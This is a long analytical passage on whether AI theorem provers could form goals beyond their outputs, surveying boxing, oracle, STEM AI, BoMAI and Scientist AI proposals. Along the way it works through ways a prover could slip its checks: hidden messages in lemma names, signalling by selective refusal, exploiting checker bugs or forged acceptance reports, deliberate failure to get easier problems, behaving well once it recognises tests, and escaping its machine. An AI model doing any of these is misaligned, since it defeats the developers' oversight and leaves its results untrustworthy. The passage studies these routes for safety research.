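Drexler compares this to engineering, where making a machine very good at one job removes what that job doesn't need, so a racing car can't carry a load of passengers and a bus will never set a speed record. He expects the same of AI when developers give it bounded objectives and penalise it for the resources it uses. Suppose a prover has a fixed amount of space for written working and proves half the statements it is given. If it used a tenth of that space to speculate about who owns its processors, it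 might prove only 48%, so training would favour the version that kept to mathematics.

Modelling that takes up no working space is harder to rule out. A large network may have capacity to spare, and extra modelling that neither helps nor hurts leaves the average reward J(θ) unchanged, so training does nothing to build it and nothing to remove it. The developers can change this by charging for computation. If C(θ) is the computation that the policy uses and λ is a price they choose, training pushes up

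J(θ) − λC(θ).

If training subtracts a penalty λ for each unit of computation, modelling that adds g to the average reward and c to the computation is worth having only if g is greater than λc. When g is zero, any positive penalty makes the modelling not worth having. Drexler notes that developers can set the penalty to shape the system and need not tie it to the cost of electricity.

The argument then depends on whether g is zero. The prover in the earlier example could rent processors after fifty minutes and raise its chance of success by 20 percentage points. If it gets stuck this way in one episode out of twenty, renting adds 0.01 to the average reward, or 10,000 more accepted proofs in a million episodes. A simple habit of renting when stuck would capture nearly all of that gain. But if prices, delays and spending limits varied between episodes, a prover that understood them would do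 better than one with a fixed habit, and training would reward that understanding.

Small leaks can have a similar effect without any rental command. A checker might run on shared machines, reject proofs that take too long, and return error messages that reveal how busy the machines are. A prover would then get more reward if it learned to write proofs that check faster at busy times. Training would have rewarded it for learning something about a data centre, but would still give it no reason to aim for a bigger one, since nothing it could write would change how busy the machines were. Training could reward the prover for influencing the machines, as well as for predicting how busy they are, only if its outputs could affect them.

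The starting point of training is a bigger problem for the economy argument. In 2019 Drexler wrote that "an efficient text-translation system will never plan a vehicle path". Developers have since found it worthwhile to train single language models that translate, write software and prove theorems. A prover that begins as one of these models already contains information about data centres, and keeping that information may require very few resources.

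Drexler's discussion of translation contains a reply, which is that knowledge of chemistry, sport and history makes a translator better at its job, but however much it has, it still only turns one text into another. A prover could likewise contain knowledge about data centres and never use it while closing subgoals, because using it takes up working space and brings no reward. This seems plausible for a prover that has only ever sent files to a checker. But such training doesn't remove the knowledge, and it gives little indication, either way, of how the prover would use it if someone later gave it a budget and a command line.

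## The case that the limits must be designed in

Developers who train a prover only on proofs have to guess what it would do with a budget and a command line, and some researchers don't want to rely on that guess. They think a mathematical or scientific system can stay safe however capable it becomes, but only if its builders restrict what it can send out, what it thinks about, which rewards it takes into account, or what they reward in training. Each of these restrictions makes the system less useful or harder to build.

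### One bit from a sealed box

Yudkowsky's Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle comes at the end of a dialogue about oracles, meaning AI systems that only answer questions. Alice thinks an oracle is obviously safer than an AI that acts in the world. Bob replies that its safety depends on how well its builders can give it the goal of answering questions and nothing else, which is hard to specify. He also asks how much safer an oracle is, because an AI that can act could do far more good.

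As further precautions, Alice puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link and runs the AI inside three layers of simulation. Bob answers that it could still manipulate the people who read its messages. She cuts the messages to a few bits and fixes their arrival time so that a delay can't carry information. The AI would use those bits to indicate which of two policies would better protect humanity from dangerous AI. Bob objects that if the builders got the AI's goals wrong, even that answer could steer the future towards a hostile AI.

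So Alice gives up on asking for advice. Instead, people will choose a theorem in advance, and the AI will look for a proof in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms for most of mathematics. A verifier will output 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, and thermite will then destroy the verifier. Bob grants that this complete system might work.

A sound verifier outputs 1 only if the theorem has a proof. Even a prover whose goal was to acquire every processor on Earth could not get a 1 for an unprovable statement, so its only choice would be whether to submit a proof it had found. The box leaves the prover almost no way to act on a goal about the world, though the prover could still have one. This is an advantage because the builders don't need to know what training has produced.

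Bob then calls the box useless. Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and he asks how the answer would save the world. She says the box could take mathematics further than humans would in two hundred years. He replies that once researchers at MIRI know exactly which theorem they want, they almost always know within about a week whether it is true. Most of their work is thinking up the theorems, so the box might put their field a month ahead. A box that suggested its own theorems would help more, but it would again have many ways to influence the people who read them.

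Bob sets a severe standard by asking whether the box would prevent a catastrophe. By any ordinary standard, a machine that settled open problems would be extremely valuable, though its answers would also frustrate mathematicians. They would learn from a 1 that a proof exists, but they would not see it. A 0 could mean that the theorem has no proof, that the prover failed to find one, or that it withheld one.

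### Getting a whole proof out

A 2022 proposal was meant to make such a box more useful. It relies on the fact that many problems besides theorems have answers that are hard to find but quick to check. Computer scientists say that a question is in the class NP if short evidence can quickly confirm a "yes". One example is whether a 600-digit number has a factor below some limit, since a single division confirms a proposed factor. Another is whether a theorem has a Lean proof of under 10,000 characters that the kernel accepts within a minute.

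A commenter objected that one bit can show only that a solution exists. The proposal's answer is to ask many questions. Suppose the shortest proof is 70,000 bits long. The first question is whether a valid proof of that length begins with 0. If so, the first bit is 0, and otherwise it is 1. The next question determines the second bit, and after 70,000 questions the whole proof is outside the box.

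This procedure requires a way to confirm each "no" as well as each "yes". The proposal uses interactive proofs, in which the verifier sends the prover a series of partly random challenges. A prover that gives a false answer will almost certainly fail some of them. In principle, this method can confirm the answer to any problem a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took.

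Spelling out a proof this way removes a choice that an ordinary prover has, though it looks absurdly slow. Suppose a Lean proof contains 40 lemmas, and the prover picks each lemma's name from 1,000 plausible ones. The names alone could carry a hidden message of about 400 bits, and the kernel would accept the proof whatever the names were. The questions instead extract the first valid proof in alphabetical order, so the prover cannot choose which proof emerges.

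The AI can still refuse to answer. If it could settle 100 questions, its choice of which ones to answer could convey up to 100 bits, perhaps enough to steer the questioners towards its own plan. The proposal treats this as a potentially fatal obstacle. It suggests running several different AIs to expose one that is holding back, or fixing in advance how each answer will determine the next question, which might make the box much less helpful. It also leaves open how much extra work the interactive proofs would require from the prover.

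The larger limit is that every question must be stated in exact mathematical form. Designing software to a specification can be stated this way, and so can finding security holes and breaking ciphers. People could misuse the last two, so the box protects people from the prover but not from its users. Soares pointed out that nobody seems close to stating the question of how to make AI safe in this form.

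### A model that thinks only about science

Another approach is to restrict what the system thinks about. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, calls one such design STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also inspect its internal computation with transparency tools to check that it isn't thinking about anything else. The main hope is that a model without a detailed picture of people would be much worse at tricking them.

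A system that doesn't represent data centres can't have the goal of acquiring one. Excluding the knowledge is stricter than necessary, but it makes inspection easier, because inspectors can look for a forbidden subject instead of trying to identify a motive. This approach suits pure mathematics best, since an engineering problem about cooling processors would reintroduce the subject. A prover that began as a language model fails the condition because it learned about data centres from text before it was trained to prove theorems.

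Hubinger is not confident that the design would be safe. Outer alignment is the question of whether we would like a model that really did optimise the training objective, and he thinks we probably would not. He expects that, in the limit, the best STEM systems would have instrumental goals that put them at odds with humans. The design therefore depends on inner alignment, which concerns what training produces, and on whether the tools can keep a model that optimises the objective from emerging.

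Restricting the model's reasoning to science may not be enough, because it could build a second model that reasons more widely. A prover might, for example, write a search program that adapts to the machines it runs on. Hubinger suggests either ruling out all internal optimisation or ensuring that any optimisation is myopic. The first option could cripple a prover, which depends on search. Both options also rely on inspection, and elsewhere in the paper he doubts that inspection tools can easily be made robust to a model that is trying to fool them.

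Hubinger also says the cost of training the system would depend on how easily machine learning masters science compared with language or robotics. He expects the restriction to science to be one of the biggest problems because it limits what the system could do, although advances in protein folding or nanotechnology could still be very valuable. The system would not help align later AI with human wishes, because its safety comes from never thinking about humans. Bob complains that a safe prover would do too little, and Hubinger adds that the system could also do harm, by producing technology that makes other powerful AI easier to build without making it any safer.

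### An agent in a locked room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) accept that their system will pursue reward, and design its setup so that the outside world is irrelevant to getting it. Their Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn no reward.

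In an episode of m steps, BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise only the expected total

E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ],

where rⱼ is the reward at step j. Nothing it does can affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then all these rewards are fixed. A plan to seize a data centre would therefore earn it nothing. BoMAI resembles the prover that wanted acceptance in the present episode by any route, except that here the builders chose the goal on purpose and took away the command for renting processors.

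The argument has a gap, because it depends on what BoMAI believes about its reward. The reward the operator enters is stored in a memory cell. BoMAI might suspect that its reward is whatever that cell contains, and that it could trick the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the cell. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this theory fits all of BoMAI's past experience exactly as well as the true one.

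To deal with this, Cohen and colleagues penalise theories that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. A theory that uses ℓ memory cells starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. If tracking the outside world takes 20 extra cells, a theory that does so starts with about a millionth of the weight of one that doesn't when β is 1/2, and 10⁻²⁰ of it when β is 1/10, other things being equal. The outside world can still change in BoMAI's theories, but a theory is penalised less if it works out those changes between episodes.

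They call a theory benign if the reward in it doesn't depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in the same episode have caused. Their safety theorem states that

lim P(from some episode onwards, BoMAI always plans with a benign theory) = 1 as β → 0.

The theorem assumes that the possibilities BoMAI considers include the true environment and the policy of a human mentor who sometimes acts in BoMAI's place. It also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that any theory that is accurate enough but not benign needs more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate one. In the proof, BoMAI's chosen theory eventually becomes accurate, and a strong enough penalty very probably stops it from choosing theories that need more memory than the truth. By the last assumption, an accurate theory that needs no more memory than the truth is benign.

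The guarantee holds only in the limit because the theorem doesn't specify the episode after which BoMAI is benign. BoMAI could plan with a dangerous theory for a billion episodes without contradicting the theorem. Making β smaller increases the chance of a benign outcome but slows learning. If the true theory needs 1,000 more cells than a crude one, then at β = 1/10 the evidence has to favour it by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to cancel the penalty. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn very early that an open door means no more reward, long before it knows enough about the outside to make plans there, but they admit that this part is hand-waving.

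The third assumption is plausible, since modelling a room and a world should take more memory than modelling the room alone, but there is little evidence for it. Cohen and colleagues looked at programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning and found that memory use rose with the size of the environment. They offer this only as a sign that the assumption can be tested. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), a journal version published two years later, still presents the result as depending on the assumption.

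They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor, while calling on the mentor less and less. But the algorithm, which they call "wildly intractable", has to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. It also has a reason to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not the answers are right. A prover whose reward comes from a sound kernel mostly avoids that problem. Like BoMAI, real provers work in short episodes, but nobody seals their hardware in a room or gives them a prior that penalises memory.

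### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict but not act. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and affordances, meaning ways to act on the world. LawZero aims to maximize intelligence while minimizing goals and affordances.

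*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed version of this case. It centres on a program called the Predictor, which takes a statement y and some context x and returns a probability Q(y | x). Training pushes this probability towards the one Bayes' rule would give from a broad prior and a fixed set of data.

Two choices in the training are meant to keep the Predictor from acquiring goals. The first is to record what people write as claims. If a mathematician says in a preprint that she has proved a conjecture, the data record that she said so. Only direct measurements, completed computations and proven statements are recorded as facts. The Predictor then has to explain why people write what they do, including when they write about wanting power or fearing death, and is not rewarded for writing like them.

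The second choice is never to reward the Predictor in training for the effects of its answers. Suppose people ask how likely it is that someone will prove a certain conjecture within ten years. If the Predictor publishes 95%, many mathematicians start work and the chance becomes 95%. If it publishes 60%, fewer do and the chance is 60%. Both forecasts are accurate, but a system rewarded for how well its published forecasts turn out would do better with the first, since it would be confident and usually right, so it would learn to make the world more predictable. Scientist AI's developers must not feed such results back into the training run, or even use them to choose between versions of the Predictor. If several answers would each come true once published, separate code chooses between them by rules that people can inspect.

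This condition rules out the usual practice of reinforcing a prover's own attempts. The Predictor learns from fixed data instead. It can work with a second component, the Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements for the Predictor to evaluate. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a proof sketch. A good sketch can justify more confidence in a conjecture than a direct guess would.

They also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. It has the form

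P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, before training has favoured some over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion. These figures are illustrative, since the theorem doesn't give values for R or C.

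The argument for a small R is that serious harm would take many false answers that fit together. If a harmful plan needed the Predictor to call 100 dangerous steps safe, and the Predictor made each mistake independently with a probability of one in ten, the chance of all 100 would be 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But a network with a hidden goal wouldn't make these mistakes independently, because one cause would produce all of them. Bengio and colleagues reply that such networks are still rare before training, whatever causes their errors, and that any tendency of training to favour them belongs in C. This is fair, but the question of what training produces then becomes a question about the size of C. They argue that C is probably small because nothing in training rewards consequences, but they don't prove it. If searching for a goal turned out to be a compact way to predict well, C could be large.

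As of July 2026, the design was still mainly a specification. The paper states what the system for labelling claims and facts must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. The Predictor is not supposed to start from an existing language model, so it would be expensive to build. Critics doubt that the method would be as sound in practice as in theory, and think it may arrive too late to matter because the leading systems advance so fast and cost so much to match.

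### When the predictor plans its own work

A predictor may start to optimise as well if people ask it hard enough questions. Hubinger raised this problem in 2020 about a related design. To say which action is best for an agent, a model very likely has to run some kind of optimisation itself, so he considers it an open question whether prediction and optimisation can be separated.

A system that does mathematics runs into this difficulty as soon as it has to manage its own computation. Suppose it has 1,000 processor-hours to spend on the Riemann hypothesis. It has the Predictor estimate which of five approaches is most likely to work, spends ten hours on that one, and then requests a new estimate. Later it has the Predictor estimate how much another 1,000 hours would raise the chance of success. Even if every answer is honest, a program that keeps requesting such estimates and acting on them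 is searching for a proof and choosing how much compute to use. If it can also rent processors, it is the kind of planner Omohundro's argument is about.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) assigns search and tool use to separate, auditable code, with a guardrail that withholds any answer whose estimated risk is too high. This improves on a trained policy because a programmer can write a penalty for using compute and a limit on the total directly into the loop, where anyone can check them. Nobody can yet read a trained prover's parameters to find out whether it takes compute use into account.

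But Bengio and colleagues' bound doesn't cover agents built on the Predictor, or several Predictors working together. So far, the guarantee applies to a system that estimates how useful more processors would be, but not to one that decides whether to rent them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that the same kind of mathematics can be used to build an agent with similar guarantees. If that works, it would answer much of the objection.

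### What a narrow output costs

Hubinger points out that doing nothing is very safe but unacceptable, because it doesn't help anyone. The provability oracle is close to that extreme. It could tell a laboratory that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, but not why it is true. A STEM system would be much more useful because it could explain the ideas in its own words, but the laboratory would then be relying on transparency tools. A system that ran the whole project for six months would be the most useful, but none of these guarantees would cover it.

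Systems with narrower outputs are generally safer but can do less. Length is a poor measure of narrowness, however. When a 70,000-bit proof is extracted one forced answer at a time, the prover's only choice is whether to refuse, whereas a one-word recommendation between two policies could decide something important. Long outputs can be fairly safe when people can state beforehand exactly what would count as correct. Theorem proving usually meets this condition because the theorem is stated first and the kernel checks the proof. It no longer does when people also want the system to decide which theorems are worth proving or how many processors to use on them.

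## Whether a prover's concerns stop at its inputs and outputs

Anyone who restricts what a prover can send out has to know where the prover ends and the rest of the world begins. That boundary is easy to define on paper, since the prover takes in a statement and returns a Lean file. But the prover might define it differently than its builders did, and its goals could concern things beyond the file.

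### What a goal can be about

In a model of agency, a Cartesian boundary separates an agent from its environment, and only actions and observations cross it. The name comes from René Descartes, who held that mind and body could each exist without the other.

A framework from 2021, which describes agents with "Cartesian world models", uses the boundary to sort goals by their subject. It starts with four sets: the possible states of the environment (E), observations (O), internal states of the agent (I) and actions (A). Four maps connect them:

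- *decide* takes the agent's internal state to an action;
- *execute* takes the action and the state of the environment to a new state of the environment;
- *observe* takes the result to an observation;
- *orient* combines the observation with the old internal state to give a new one.

A prover's internal state includes the statement to be proved and the steps it has tried. *Decide* outputs a Lean file. *Execute* covers everything the file then causes, including the checker's verdict on some server. *Observe* returns an error message or a report of success, and *orient* adds this to what the prover takes into account next.

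A goal is a function that scores members of one or more of these sets. A paperclip maximiser scores states of the environment by how many paperclips they contain. A question-answering system scores internal states and actions together, because an answer's score depends on the question. A prover could have any of the following goals.

| What the goal scores | The prover's goal | What else would satisfy it |
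|---|---|---|
| E | The theorem gets proved | A proof by a rival program |
| O | A report of acceptance arrives | A forged report |
| I | Its own memory records a success | An edit to that memory |
| I and A | This output is a valid proof of this input | Nothing |

A goal about actions alone would favour the same output whatever the statement, so no useful prover could have one. Two of the goals in the table matter most here:

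F(i, a) = 1 if a is a valid proof of the statement in i, and 0 otherwise;

G(e) = 1 if e contains a proof of the theorem, and 0 otherwise.

If the prover can only send files to a sound checker, and nobody else is working on the theorem, G becomes 1 exactly when F does, so the same outputs are best for both goals.

They lead to different choices when some output can bring about acceptance, or a proof, by another route. Suppose the prover has time for one last output, and its best attempt at a proof has a 40% chance of being valid. It could instead submit a false proof that exploits a bug in the checker, or output a message that the surrounding software would pass to a rival prover with a 60% chance of success. The expected scores are as follows.

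| Goal | Best attempt | False proof | Message to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| This output is a valid proof of this input | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| A report of acceptance arrives | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| The theorem gets proved | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |

With only the first option available, nobody could tell the three goals apart.

A goal about inputs and outputs looks safe in these tables because they cover only one output. A prover that adds up F over many outputs would have the same reason as Omohundro's chess robot to resist being switched off. The researchers behind the framework make this point about an agent that maximises its total approval from a human overseer. So F keeps the prover from caring about the world only if the prover also ignores its later outputs.

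A prover that looked ahead would also care which statements it received. Suppose it can prove 90% of easy statements and 20% of hard ones, and the developers start giving easy statements to any prover that keeps failing. If it deliberately failed to prove ten hard statements, it would lose two proofs on average. If the next hundred statements were then easy instead of hard, it would gain seventy.

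The framework's proposed repair is to make the goal conditional on the input, so that the prover treats the statement as fixed and considers only which output is best for it. However, a rule that scores outputs for each input is mathematically the same as one that scores input-output pairs. The difference would have to lie in how the prover reasons, and the framework's researchers say they are still confused about what follows from this.

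### What a million proofs reveal

As the earlier discussion of coherence showed, any behaviour maximises some score over histories and outputs. Under the 2021 framework, the same behaviour also usually fits goals about quite different things. In its example, Alice refuses to enter a perfect virtual-reality simulation. The natural explanation is that she cares about the real world, but she might care only about her observations and intensely dislike the observation of entering a simulation. The second explanation also fits everything she does, but it needs a special clause for every such case, so the framework's advice is to guess the simplest goal that fits.

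Simplicity doesn't clearly settle whether a prover would have goals beyond its inputs and outputs. For a program that has seen only Lean, "this output is a valid proof of this input" is probably a much simpler goal than "the theorem gets proved", because the second requires some picture of a world that contains proofs. A language model already has that picture, so it could represent either goal with little added complexity.

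An agent's behaviour occasionally rules out a type of goal. Suppose a world consists of one switch, which an agent can flip or leave alone. An agent that always flips it can't be acting on a preference about the switch's position, since it would be leaving the position it prefers half the time. But a reader pointed out that an agent indifferent between the two positions could do anything, and the researchers agreed that they also needed to assume that no two outcomes have the same score.

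This limits what anyone can infer from a prover's record. If F and G both predict every proof in a sealed set-up, even a million proofs won't change the odds between them. A test has to offer an option that a prover would take more often under one goal than the other. Suppose a prover with goal G would send the message to the rival 60% of the time, while one with goal F would send it 2% of the time, out of habit. A single refusal then multiplies the odds in favour of G by 0.4/0.98, or about 0.41. Ten independent refusals would multiply them by about 0.0001. But ten refusals from the same prover may not be independent. If it recognises the tests and expects the developers to retrain any prover that sends the message, it will refuse every time, and the last nine refusals add almost no evidence.

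The framework's other result is that rewarding a prover for valid outputs doesn't determine which type of goal it learns. As with the maze of red doors, a prover with goal F would get the same rewards as one that tries to bring about a world in which its outputs count as valid. The researchers suggest rewarding a system for how it reasons as well as for what it does, for example for valuing its outputs instead of their consequences. That would take better tools for reading a network's internal computation. Without them, a perfect score is evidence of skill at proving theorems, but developers would still have to guess which goal the training produced.

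### The boundary as a convenience

No physical barrier corresponds to the Cartesian boundary. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to change. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and alter herself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her.

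"Embedded Agency" contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game from outside it, with Emmy, who is part of the world she acts in. Developers describe a prover as if it were Alexei, but it is in Emmy's position. Its output is a pattern of charges in a memory chip. Producing that pattern takes time, draws power, warms a room and adds lines to a log, and the description of what the prover can do includes none of these effects. An operator can also pause it, copy it or overwrite its parameters without sending it any input.

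Bensinger (2014), in *Bridge Collapse*, calls a reasoner Cartesian if it treats itself as separate from the physical universe. Such a system would assume that the environment can affect it only by sending it observations. It could consider the hypothesis that a falling object might destroy it only as a strange sequence of inputs. One of Bensinger's readers imagined a Cartesian AI that looks for more computing power, finds a large amount within easy reach, and destroys itself by starting to reprogram those computers, not realizing that it is running on them.

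A Cartesian prover's goals need not stop at its inputs and outputs. In reply to readers, Bensinger grants that such a system could have preferences about its own memory, its actions or its environment, and mentions one design with preferences about its environment. A strictly Cartesian prover that wanted a theorem proved would not understand that more processors could speed up its own thinking, because in its model of the world its thinking doesn't happen on processors. But it could understand that a rival program would run faster on them, so it would still have a reason to fill a data centre with computers running other programs.

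A capable learner might not keep the Cartesian picture either. Another reader pointed out that people begin as intuitive dualists and revise this view. Even those who believe in immaterial souls know that drugs and head injuries change how a person thinks. A learning system might similarly come to include itself in its model of the environment. Bensinger's main worry about strict Cartesians is that they would never become generally intelligent. If that is right, a builder can't keep a very capable system safe by relying on it not to see itself as part of the world.

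Placing oneself in the world creates a difficulty of its own, which Demski and Garrabrant illustrate with an agent that searches for proofs. The agent wants as much money as possible and can take either five dollars or ten. It takes the five if it finds a proof that this leads to more money than taking the ten, and otherwise it takes the ten. Let P be the statement "if I take five I get five, and if I take ten I get nothing". Suppose P had a proof. With enough time the agent would find it and take the five. The first half of P would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent's proof system can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. The agent therefore finds the proof and takes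 the five dollars.

A prover that reasoned about its own outputs in this way might prove that renting processors would gain it nothing, merely because it was not going to rent them. But this offers little protection. People know that they are part of the world and still take the ten dollars, so some way of reasoning works well enough in practice, even though nobody has a satisfactory theory of it. A trained system could learn such a way without anyone writing it down.

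### Learning that one runs on a machine

A prover might begin with a goal about proofs and statements, and later learn that both are patterns in a server's memory. Demski and Garrabrant call this kind of problem an ontological crisis, in which a system discovers that its model, or even its goal, uses basic categories that don't match the real world.

A prover may keep the same goal as it learns about the world, just as people kept their ordinary desires after learning that they consist of atoms. It could know all about processors and still judge steps only by whether they close the remaining subgoals. A commenter in a separate forum discussion argues similarly that an AI programmer need not ask which actions make it most probable that the software gets written, a question to which taking over the world could be one answer. On this view, training has shaped the agent to write code, and it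 will care about the wider question only if training has shaped it to care. This is plausible if the agent's habits are specific, but it assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether training on hard problems produces specific habits or a general search for whatever works.

Alternatively, the prover could translate its goal into the new categories. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes how an artificial agent might do this deliberately. The agent would match the states of its old model with those of the new one, so that actions have as nearly as possible the same effects in both, and then transfer the scores from the old states to the new ones.

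For a prover, this procedure may produce more than one good translation. The old model represents a proof as either open or complete. In the new model, "complete" could mean "the file that this run outputs contains a proof" or "some file, somewhere, contains a proof". If nobody else was working on the same statements in training, the prover's steps always changed both facts together, so both translations fit equally well. Under the narrow translation, the prover still cares about its own output, though it might now want to protect the run from a power cut. Under the broad one, it has the goal from the Riemann scenario. A trained network need not carry out any such procedure, but its goals could generalise either way for the same reason.

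A goal may also fail to apply at all. The 2021 framework gives the example of someone who values certain arrangements of a three-dimensional world, then learns that the world has four dimensions. Her old values don't cover the new states, so she has to work out what she now wants. A prover in this position might no longer have a clear aim, or might fall back on some other habit from training. The researchers thought AI systems would probably remain capable through such a discovery, as people have, but they worried more about what would happen to the goal. A system that came to think of itself as the whole universe could no longer distinguish a goal about its own decisions from a goal about the state of the world.

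### The circuit that became a radio

These possibilities all involve a system that knows something about the world, but a system can exploit the world without knowing anything about it. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, 2002) describes an evolutionary algorithm used to design an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls regularly. The algorithm tried ways of connecting transistors on a real circuit board, kept those that scored best and varied them to make the next generation. One successful circuit was a radio receiver instead of an oscillator. It picked up and amplified signals from nearby laboratory computers, using the board's tracks as an aerial.

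The experimenters had in effect assumed that the circuit ended at the edge of the board, but selection acted on whatever affected the score, including things beyond the board. Yet nobody would suppose that the transistors wanted computers in the room. If someone had removed the computers, the circuit would have had nothing to amplify, and it would have done nothing to get them back.

Suppose a checker has an obscure fault that sometimes makes it accept an invalid file when its machine runs short of memory. Training could then strengthen a habit of writing enormous files, even in a prover that has no concept of memory. The habit wouldn't be a sign that the prover has a goal about the world, but it would show that a prover without such a goal can still behave in ways that depend on more than mathematics.

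### Could mathematics alone reveal the world?

In a forum debate on using AI to produce mathematics, one participant argued that an agent that thinks only about mathematical problems won't take over the real world, because it doesn't need to know that the real world exists, and nobody can deduce this from first principles. One objection was that even a pure problem-solver needs computing power. The reply was that its developers would supply plenty anyway.

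A supporter added that developers could keep the training data free of hints about people and physics, and hide the nature of the machine from the AI. An AI that specialised in human biology might work out how to manipulate its operators, but one that specialised in mathematics would have too few clues. The supporter conceded that some imaginable superintelligence might still escape, but said a slightly superhuman proof assistant wouldn't need to be nearly that powerful. Training on computer code as well would be harder to make safe, since developers would have to strip out variable names and other such hints.

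Their critic replied that nobody knows how to keep computers secure against human attackers, let alone against a superhuman program already running on them. Such a program could know little about ordinary life and still take over its own machine, then infect a developer's computer when the developer logged in to debug it. The critic also doubted, like Bob, that a safely boxed prover could save the world, and added that people who wanted to understand its proofs would have to let it communicate far more than a yes or a no.

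The supporter agreed that a mathematical AI probably wouldn't solve the larger problem, and claimed only that it would be safer than an AI that knew about computers and humans. The two sides were therefore closer than they first appeared, but they hadn't settled what a prover could find out from mathematics.

The case that a prover would know nothing about our world is very strong if its only information comes from having its proofs checked. One participant proposed starting with no data, as DeepMind's MuZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Suppose such a prover invents its own statements and receives only a kernel's verdicts on its proofs. The verdicts depend only on the text of the proofs, so they would be the same in a universe with different physics and no humans, and can't be evidence about ours. The prover might conceive of a machine that runs it, but it would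 have no reason to favour the correct description of that machine over countless others.

The evolved circuit suggests one way around this, since it used radio waves without any information about radio. A prover could likewise stumble on a fault in its software without any information about computers. But the algorithm could improve the circuit gradually, because slightly better reception raised the score slightly. Breaking out of a computer usually takes a series of precise steps, with no increase in score until the last one works. If it took ten steps with a hundred options at each, a blind attempt would have a one in 10²⁰ chance of succeeding. Insecure machines are therefore much more dangerous when the programs running on them have information about computers.

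Ordinary mathematical data would start to teach a prover about the world. Files in Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics for Lean, typically open with a copyright notice that includes a year and people's names, and they contain comments in English. In another forum exchange, someone proposed a milestone for AI: a system that could solve more than 95% of International Mathematical Olympiad problems without having seen any human proofs, problems or libraries. The first reply asked whether the system could see existing computer-generated proofs, research papers with the proofs cut out, or a huge collection of human writing that lacked only mathematical proofs. A system trained on that last collection would never have seen a human proof, but it would know about data centres and the people who run them.

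A prover can also learn about the world from feedback on its proofs. This feedback may include ratings from people as well as the leaks from a checker's time limits described earlier. If mathematicians rate the proofs for clarity, a prover that began knowing nothing could learn which kinds of argument people find convincing, including some that should not convince them.

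## Whether training in episodes makes a prover indifferent to what follows

A prover is trained in a series of short attempts, or episodes, each with its own reward. The usual training algorithm gives an output no credit for what happens in later episodes, which is some reason to expect the prover to care only about the current one. Such a prover could know a great deal about data centres and still have no use for one that opens next month. But a habit or goal can survive without credit, and the episodes may be less separate than they look.

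### Where the credit goes

Training pushes up the average reward, J(θ) = E[R(x, y)], for statements x and outputs y. Write π_θ(y | x) for the probability that a prover with parameters θ outputs y when given x. Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes most reinforcement learning on language models, adjust θ in the direction

∇J(θ) = E[R(x, y) ∇ log π_θ(y | x)].

∇ is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises a quantity fastest, so ∇ log π_θ(y | x) is the direction that makes output y more probable as a reply to statement x. The reward from the same episode, R(x, y), sets the size of the change. Most versions subtract a typical reward from R, so that better-than-usual outputs become more probable and worse-than-usual ones less probable. This makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average direction.

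When an attempt has many steps, the logarithm becomes a sum with one term per step, and the same reward R multiplies every term. An early lemma therefore gets credit when the kernel accepts the finished proof, so training rewards foresight within an episode. But if an output makes the next attempt easier, the extra reward is part of the next episode's R, which multiplies only the terms for that episode's output.

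Suppose the developers forget to wipe a disk between episodes, so the prover can spend some of its time writing notes that will help in the next one. If the disk has no notes and the prover writes none, its expected reward for the episode is 0.3. Writing notes lowers the expected reward for the current episode by 0.1 and raises it for the next by 0.5.

| | Writes notes | Doesn't write notes |
|---|---|---|
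| Last attempt left notes | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Last attempt left none | 0.2 | 0.3 |

In either row, the prover does 0.1 better by not writing. But a prover that always writes averages 0.7, and one that never writes averages 0.3.

Let p be the probability that it writes, and let a single parameter control p through the usual S-shaped curve, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). For that curve, ∇ log π_θ is 1 − p when the prover writes and −p when it doesn't. If p is 0.9 and the last attempt left notes, the average update is

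0.9 × 0.1 × 0.7 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.009.

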